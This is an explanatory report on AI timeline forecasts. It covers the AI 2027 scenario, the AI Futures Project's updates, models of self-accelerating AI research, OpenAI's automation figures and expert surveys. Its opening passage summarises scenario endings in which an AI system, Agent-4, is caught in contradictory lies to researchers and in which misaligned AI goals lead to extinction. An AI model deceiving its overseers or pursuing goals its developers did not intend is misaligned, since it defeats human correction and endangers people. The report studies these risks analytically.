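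In the AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model that reasons in English. The new model speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the US government makes the company's American competitors sell it most of their compute, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Researchers use the new model, whose reasoning they can read, to develop successors with the goals they intended. People get cures for diseases and a basic income, but a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI.

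Both endings belong to the high case because superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in one and April 2028 in the other. The outcome is extinction or abundance depending on whether researchers give AI the goals they intend, which none of the OECD's nine indicators measures.

### The most likely year and the median

The authors called the story their best guess and one of many possible futures. They aimed for accuracy and didn't recommend either ending. In November 2025 they added a note to the AI Futures Project's website to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

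The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 and 2030 10% each, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%, and the forecaster gives an 80% chance to the years after 2027.

Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2027 when the team started writing, but it had moved later by publication. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026) that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes.

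### How the authors' dates have changed

The dates first moved later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the forecast dates for full automation earlier. It defined full automation as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

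One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the part above 1 grows exponentially. The number of months until full automation is then

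D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at full automation and D is the time that u − 1 takes to double.

Kokotajlo's median estimates, as the AI Futures Project reports them, were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at full automation and a doubling time of five months. These put full automation 21 months away, in May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of it vary. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4. The date would be May 2029 if today's uplift were 1.2, and September 2027 if it were 4.

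The group's full model gave similar dates whether it used uplift, time horizons or company revenue, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for a little more confidence. But each forecaster had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that their existing views might have biased those choices. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own dates also weren't getting closer together, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning" in the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

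Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, roughly meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

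They changed their forecasts because of METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of this size had come five months earlier than in AI 2027. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in AI 2027, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

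The November forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation has AI speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, roughly what OpenBrain achieves in early 2026, so real progress would be months behind the story.

The dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they show how soon the technology could arrive. Anyone who expects governments or companies to intervene has reason to choose later dates.

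Other researchers who take the automation of AI research seriously have given it lower odds. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

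### Why write one detailed story?

The AI Futures Project published a concrete story along with its probabilities. Lifland told AXRP that nobody had worked through an AI takeover step by step in a way the team found plausible. A story also lets readers point to the event they disagree with, and more people will finish a story than an abstract argument.

By writing in detail, the authors also learned how hard it was to justify a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months. They tried for a while to write one, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic and allowed such a long delay. They kept a hopeful ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

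A single story is also easier to compare with events than a broad range of outcomes, because it has a schedule. If AI reaches a milestone six months after the date in the story, progress is behind schedule, and the authors can adjust their forecasts.

The obvious objection is that a story can be unlikely even when each step in it is plausible. Suppose a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers may overlook this, because experiments suggest that added detail can make a story seem more likely.

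Lifland accepts that most of the story's details are unlikely. He recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that AI develops in it. But any future will contain many details that nobody would have thought likely. The team therefore tried to choose the most likely option for the major questions, such as when AI takes off and whether it develops harmful goals, and filled in the remaining details.

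He also argues that choosing the most likely event at every point would make the story too ordinary. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. But over three years, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events.

This is a good defense of details that could change without affecting the "race" ending. For example, China could steal a different model in a different month and the race would continue. The defense is weaker for steps the ending depends on. If AI systems keep reasoning in readable English, or can't learn research taste, the story changes completely. The ending can't be more likely than the least likely of the steps it depends on.

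### Abundance or extinction

People can expect the same capabilities and disagree about whether they are good news. In October 2024, Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what could go right. He described AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and that a company could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *AI 2027* uses the same phrase for OpenBrain in June 2027.

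Amodei thought such systems could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expected them to help prevent or cure most diseases and reduce poverty. He didn't expect everything to change at once, because experiments on living things take time and clinical trials depend on people and institutions. In the race ending, which has fewer such delays, AI-designed factories build more factories, and new medicines arrive every week by mid-2028.

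For about two years, the race ending looks like a faster version of Amodei's essay. By late 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and most people think researchers have solved the problem of controlling AI. People in that world couldn't tell from the benefits alone whether AI had the goals its developers intended.

Amodei largely set that question aside in the essay, although he wrote that the risks were what stood between humanity and a good future. AI 2027 centers on it. So the essay isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely, and AI 2027's "race" ending doesn't show that the medical benefits won't come.

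They also treat competition with China differently. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead by scaling up quickly and limiting rivals' access to chips. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing such a lead. Aschenbrenner also wanted the US to stay ahead, but partly so that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety.

By 2026, Amodei and the AI Futures Project both wanted to slow AI development, though by very different amounts. Amodei's proposed law would delay each generation of models by only two or three months. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen as wanting development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", under a deal that the US and China could verify. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, delays superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that even with that delay, only 8% of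 Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

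## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

AI could take over AI research without changing the pace of progress much if new ideas got harder to find as fast as the number of automated researchers grew. Progress would keep speeding up only if each advance brought the next one sooner, without more chips or people. Researchers often call this self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

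### The feedback condition

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes more research, because the company has already used the easier ideas.

Economists compare the two effects with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and the company has twice as many AI researchers to do it. So

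time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at a steady pace. If r is higher, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is lower, each takes more.

If the first doubling takes 6 months and r = 1.2, each later doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so they take 6, 5.3, 4.8 and 4.2 months, and so on. Their total never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, however many there are. As with the OECD's accelerating time horizons, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because r is assumed to stay the same forever. In practice r would fall at some point, since there is a limit to what a chip can do.

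With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. The first four take 6, 7.1, 8.5 and 10.1 months. After 55 months the company is still working on its sixth doubling, which takes 14 months.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, lists several. The table below applies the formula to four of them, again assuming the first doubling takes 6 months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

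| Evidence behind the estimate | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 15% longer | 10.3 years |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 4% shorter | 4.1 years |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take five years. An r of 1.07 technically produces an explosion, but for the first few years it would be hard to distinguish from the middle case.

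However, progress can surge even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and automation suddenly gives the company ten times as much research effort, making progress ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes 18 days instead of 6 months. Each later doubling takes longer, but the pace only returns to about one every 6 months after thirteen doublings. By then, 27 months have passed and software is roughly 8,000 times as efficient, compared with about 23 times at the old pace. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Still, confidence that r is below 1 isn't enough to rule out the high case.

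### What the simple model leaves out

The biggest omission is compute for experiments. Automated researchers have to test their ideas, and doubling their number doesn't double the chips available for testing. They could make up for this by choosing experiments better or running smaller ones, but nobody knows how much that would help.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Tadepalli reports that their result depended on what they counted as compute. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was about zero, so extra researchers without extra chips would achieve nothing. How much a chip shortage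 would slow automated research therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model.

The simple model also assumes that AI does all of the research. Suppose it does 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantities and people do the other 10%. If every task is strictly necessary, research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, because the people can give the remaining tasks only ten times as much attention as before. If doing more of one task partly makes up for doing less of another, the limit is higher. In Tadepalli's model it is

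maximum research speed = (1 / human share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0 and a human share of 10%, the limit is 10. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 370. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, and Tadepalli borrowed the value from a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built an influential early model of this feedback in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). He multiplied compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute".

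In Davidson's model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute grows. Some of those tasks are in chip design and AI research, so effective compute then grows faster. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that AI needed 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of these tasks as to do 20% of them, and his median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years.

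The size of that gap accounts for much of the difference between the slow and fast cases. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross and a 100-fold gap would take two. In 2023 forecasters had little evidence about the gap, because METR had not yet published its time horizons.

Davidson also let spending and hardware grow, so his three-year figure doesn't show whether software alone could keep accelerating. He studied that question in 2025 with Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden. According to Tadepalli, they started from full automation and asked what would follow. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, while Davidson and Houlden had a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The latter range includes both cases worked out above.

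### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project describes three stages in its December 2025 model. AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then the intelligence explosion begins (LessWrong (Curated & Popular) podcast, 2025).

The model's first stage estimates when coding will become fully automated, and small changes in its parameters move that date by years. The AI Futures Project reports that when Kokotajlo lowered his required 80% horizon from three years to one, he also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

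A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, shows how much such changes matter. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Assumptions | Months to full automation of coding if the doubling time stays the same | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling takes 5.5 months, three-year horizon needed | 66 | 39 |
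| First doubling takes 4 months, one-year horizon needed | 42 | 27 |

Kokotajlo's two changes bring the date forward by two years if the doubling time stays constant and by one year if it shrinks. The 10% speed-up matters about as much as both changes together. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree strongly about whether horizon growth will speed up like this, and that forecasts can differ vastly as a result. They also say it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation, and partly for that reason they added the method based on coding uplift.

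Automating coding might not speed up research much by itself. The group's 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor ran from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Near the low end, further acceleration would depend almost entirely on the second stage, in which AI learns to choose good experiments, while near the high end automated coding would be enough to produce the high case.

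A forecaster can therefore get a slow case from the model by assuming either that automation comes late or that it brings little acceleration. If automation comes late, a government that sees no acceleration in 2030 could still face it in 2033. If automation comes early but research soon slows down again, AI may be well above trend in 2030 but improving no faster than before.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

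Most models of AI research represent it as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI system can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, although in ordinary usage it would count as capability.

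In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, and extra speed in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI gets cheaper and better at the same tasks, but the remaining tasks still depend on people, who slow the research down. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the company is left with a fixed workforce of AI researchers looking for ideas that keep getting harder to find.

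Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to be greater than 1:

efficiency return = g / n

capability return = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × n)

The efficiency return is r from the simple model, applied to the cost of running AI. The letters stand for the inputs below. The three growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so 0.92 means growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

| Input | Central value | Range |
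|---|---|---|
| g, growth in efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| n, growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| h, growth in time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| s, share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The least familiar input is k, which converts AI's time horizon into the share of research it can automate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. If k is 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

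At the central values, the efficiency return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 and the capability return is about 3.45. Both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition holds only narrowly.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency return was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws.

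The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The paper warns that the historical data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

Tadepalli then calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if researchers knew each input exactly. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of it, and knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85% of the draws in the top fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

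In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, knowing the growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether acceleration would sustain itself. The growth rate does matter for when AI can do a given task, and forecasters argue a great deal about whether horizons double every seven months or every four.

### How firm is the efficiency estimate?

Tadepalli's central value for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates:

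- The compute needed to run open-weight models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell at a rate of 1.17 a year, or 3.2-fold. This gets half the weight because it is the only one that measures the cost of running AI.
- The compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance fell at a rate of 0.99 a year between 2012 and 2023.
- The equivalent rate for image recognition was 0.92.
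- A study that retrained old model designs, with and without particular innovations, found a rate of only 0.09 for gains that didn't depend on scale.

The last three estimates each get a sixth of the weight. If all four had equal weight, the average would be 0.79 and the efficiency return would be 0.92, just below the threshold. Tadepalli has a good reason for favoring the first estimate, but that estimate comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.

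The 0.09 figure is especially important for the high case. The study it comes from accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes that help more as models get larger. A developer whose training runs never grew would have gained only about 2.6-fold. Self-sustaining acceleration has to work on fixed hardware, so if that finding holds for future research, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and automated research would slow down quickly.

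The other half of the ratio, growth in research input, is also open to dispute. Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff, which at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release. But companies were also buying far more compute for experiments. Counting that compute as a research input raises the input's growth rate from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lowers the efficiency return to 0.8. The more past progress depended on growing compute, the less progress we should expect from AI researchers whose compute isn't growing.

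The capability condition looks safer, although the evidence for k is thin. Tadepalli estimated k from 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, but the capability return is still about 1.4. The return falls below 1 if σ is also zero. The assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length is harder to defend, since the agents in the NeurIPS test ran hundreds of experiments and still abandoned promising directions too early.

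Some omissions make acceleration look too likely, and others too unlikely. The model leaves out compute for experiments, a shortage of which could stop the process. But it would also count an AI system that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out the route that matters most in AI 2027. In the model, AI never automates research completely, so the model can't describe what would happen if it did.

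### What OpenAI's records show

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on how much research its agents already do. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

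By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. Research was not necessarily going four times as fast, since people still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents produced. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

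The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the results were:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks in October than of the shorter tasks in March. So at a given success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend, but this comparison can't show whether it matches the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents, so the figures don't isolate the change in ability.

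Naam reads the same data as evidence against the high case. He finds that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly in OpenAI's data between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The two readings are compatible if agents quickly got better at tasks they had usually failed but remained unreliable.

The 46% figure for OpenAI covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, so it doesn't show that AI does 46% of the company's research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider slower scenarios once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, but nobody outside the companies can yet check whether that threshold has been reached. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only totals,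 so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks and says compute may become a more important one. EconoTimes reports that, in a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. Giving up that much compute would make little sense if compute were already the only thing holding research back. But the question was hypothetical, and an answer about today's agents doesn't show what a thousand times as many would be worth.

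### Do agents find efficiency gains?

OpenAI's figures mostly concern capability, so they only indirectly address Tadepalli's uncertainty, which is mostly about efficiency. A public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible is a more direct test, because every new record is a gain in efficiency.

In April, METR (2026) reviewed the contest's history and found that four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 credited an AI agent alongside a person. The agents' contributions, which METR described as relatively shallow, included faster memory access and a more efficient way of computing the model's error. All four agents were specialized systems that teams had built for this kind of research, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary coding agent could find.

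These are real efficiency gains, but a handful of small ones isn't enough to estimate r. That would require knowing how many more gains agents find when someone spends ten times as much on them, and how quickly the gains run out. In July, METR (2026) concluded that many claims of AI speeding up algorithmic progress were credible, but that it was hard to tell by how much. Most of the good tests have no human results for comparison, or compare agents only with people who had 8 or 40 hours.

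### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They asked participants how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean progress had become three times as fast.

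METR reports that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought it unlikely that physical compute would speed up significantly. They thought any rapid acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

The survey also asked both groups what would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median forecast would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. This would remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, which many already expected by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed would consider a threefold acceleration more likely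 than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more skeptical.

The small group of experts was not typical of AI researchers. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, although three others had research experience in machine learning. Some participants also seem to have understood the questions differently. The survey is more useful for showing which evidence they cared about than for its percentages.

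A threefold acceleration also wouldn't have to be self-sustaining, because a one-time gain from automating routine work could produce the same speed-up as the start of an intelligence explosion. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that the threefold threshold is closer than most participants thought.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026. Erdil also led the work behind the chess estimate of 0.83, the lowest central estimate that Tadepalli lists.

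Erdil said the main disagreement was over the "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself by using a fixed pool of compute ever more efficiently. Erdil would count it only if the feedback continued through many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence in this and put the chance at 10–20% over the next three years, which Patel summarizes as around 20% before 2029.

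A one-in-five chance that full automation arrives very soon is high for someone whose median date is 2040, but the two estimates are compatible.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies were getting close to automating the whole research process, and he put the chance of this happening in 2027 slightly above 50%. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, though he admitted some uncertainty. He thought weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do would then disappear fairly quickly.

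Much of this reply concerns when AI will automate research, whereas Erdil's main doubt is about how far the feedback would go afterwards. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on both. For example, if he gave full automation before 2029 an 80% chance, reaching 50% overall would require at least a 63% chance that an explosion follows in time. Tadepalli's results make it hard to justify that much confidence in an explosion from historical data, although his model leaves out the superhuman research taste that Kokotajlo expects.

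Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that 20% and 50% aren't hugely different and that either would justify preparing for a radically changed world. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that AI will by then be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil is right, Kokotajlo's dates were too early, but an intelligence explosion could still begin once AI automates the rest of the research.

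## How forecasters justify so wide a range

Forecasters who take the low, middle and high cases seriously end up with a very wide range for 2030, because small differences in growth compound, people define the milestone differently, experts disagree, and the model behind a forecast may be wrong. Some of that width reflects real uncertainty about AI, but some comes from combining answers to different questions.

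### Small differences compound

In METR's November 2026 results, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. The table shows what 27 hours would become by the end of 2027 (13 months later) and the end of 2030 (49 months later).

| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress halts | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| The first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 30% longer than the last | 190 hours | 2,000 hours |
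| The horizon doubles every 7 months | 100 hours | 3,500 hours |
| The horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 330 hours | 340,000 hours |

For a person working 2,000 hours a year, the last column runs from about three and a half days to 170 years.

An error in the starting point changes every forecast by the same factor, but an error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 54 hours, every figure in the table doubles, and each milestone on a steady trend arrives one doubling time earlier. If horizons double every four months instead of every 3.6, the forecast for the end of 2027 falls by about a fifth, and the one for the end of 2030 falls by more than half.

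The ranking of the cases can also change over time. The slowing path stays ahead of the seven-month trend until early 2030 because its first doublings are quick. Strong results in 2028 would therefore not rule out a slowdown.

*Long range subjective probability* reports that many scholars argue long-range prediction gets harder because noise compounds over time. Tiny errors in a weather simulation's inputs, for example, can spoil it within weeks. A weather forecaster can still predict the usual temperature for the season, but AI capability has no usual level to predict.

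Uncertainty about the doubling time justifies a wide range of time horizons. The range of actual abilities may be much narrower, because the time horizon loses its meaning as a measure when it gets very long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and 340,000 hours is over 40,000 times as long. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, METR put the upper bound at 2.3 times the central estimate.

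### The same event, 69 years apart

Two forecasts can differ by decades because they use different definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%. Grace and colleagues gave random groups of respondents different versions of some questions to find out how much wording mattered.

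One group of respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labor. Both groups were told to consider only feasibility and ignore adoption.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. These dates, often called medians, are the midpoints of a pooled forecast, not the answer of a typical researcher.

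The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labor also requires economic deployment, but the survey's instructions excluded that. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

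Even the format of the question affected the forecasts. The combined answer was 17 years away when respondents named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of beating people at every task, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

The dates also moved quickly. The midpoint for every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years in little more than a year. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 answers predate reasoning models and the recent results in mathematics, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

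A definition of AGI that looks easier to meet doesn't always lead to an earlier forecast. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labor. Although this leaves out physical work, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These forecasts assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance for 2050 gives an overall chance of only about 40% by that year.

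Prediction platforms tend to produce earlier dates, partly because they need verifiable criteria. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, one such platform, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They add that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

Combining these answers gives a range of 2033 to 2116, from which a planner can learn very little about AI. A ministry preparing for the automation of office work should choose one definition and look at the spread of dates for it. Still, if a small change in a question's wording moves the answer by decades, respondents probably don't have firm beliefs about the date, and no single year deserves much trust.

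### How much experts disagree

Experts also give very different answers to the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the overall spread comes from this disagreement. Its panel had 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. On many questions, each expert gave a lower, central and upper estimate, which shows how uncertain that person was.

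The spread of a group's forecasts, measured as variance, has two parts:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their central estimates

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030 and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each expert's forecast has a variance of 25. The variance between the experts is also 25, because each estimate is 5 points from their average. The total variance is 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 points.

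Murphy and colleagues found almost the same split in their data. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. If all the experts agreed on a central estimate, the variance would fall by about half, but the range would narrow by less than a third, because its width is proportional to the square root of the variance. In the example, the standard deviation would fall from about 7 points to 5.

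For one question, experts forecast what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them expected at least 50%, and a quarter expected 10% or less. Individual experts' own ranges were nearly as wide as this spread. Each expert gave a lower estimate, with a one in four chance that the result would fall below it, and an upper estimate, with a one in four chance that the result would exceed it. The median lower estimate was 10%, and the median upper estimate was 43%.

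A single combined forecast hides this disagreement. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median expert gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048. But a quarter of the experts put the chance below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. A reader who saw only the 20% might think most experts considered it unlikely but possible.

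Asking only one profession would not narrow the range much either. Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. Karger and colleagues likewise found much more disagreement within groups than between them. Experts also drew opposite conclusions from the same few years. One member of the panel wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years, while another called recent progress "qualitatively immense".

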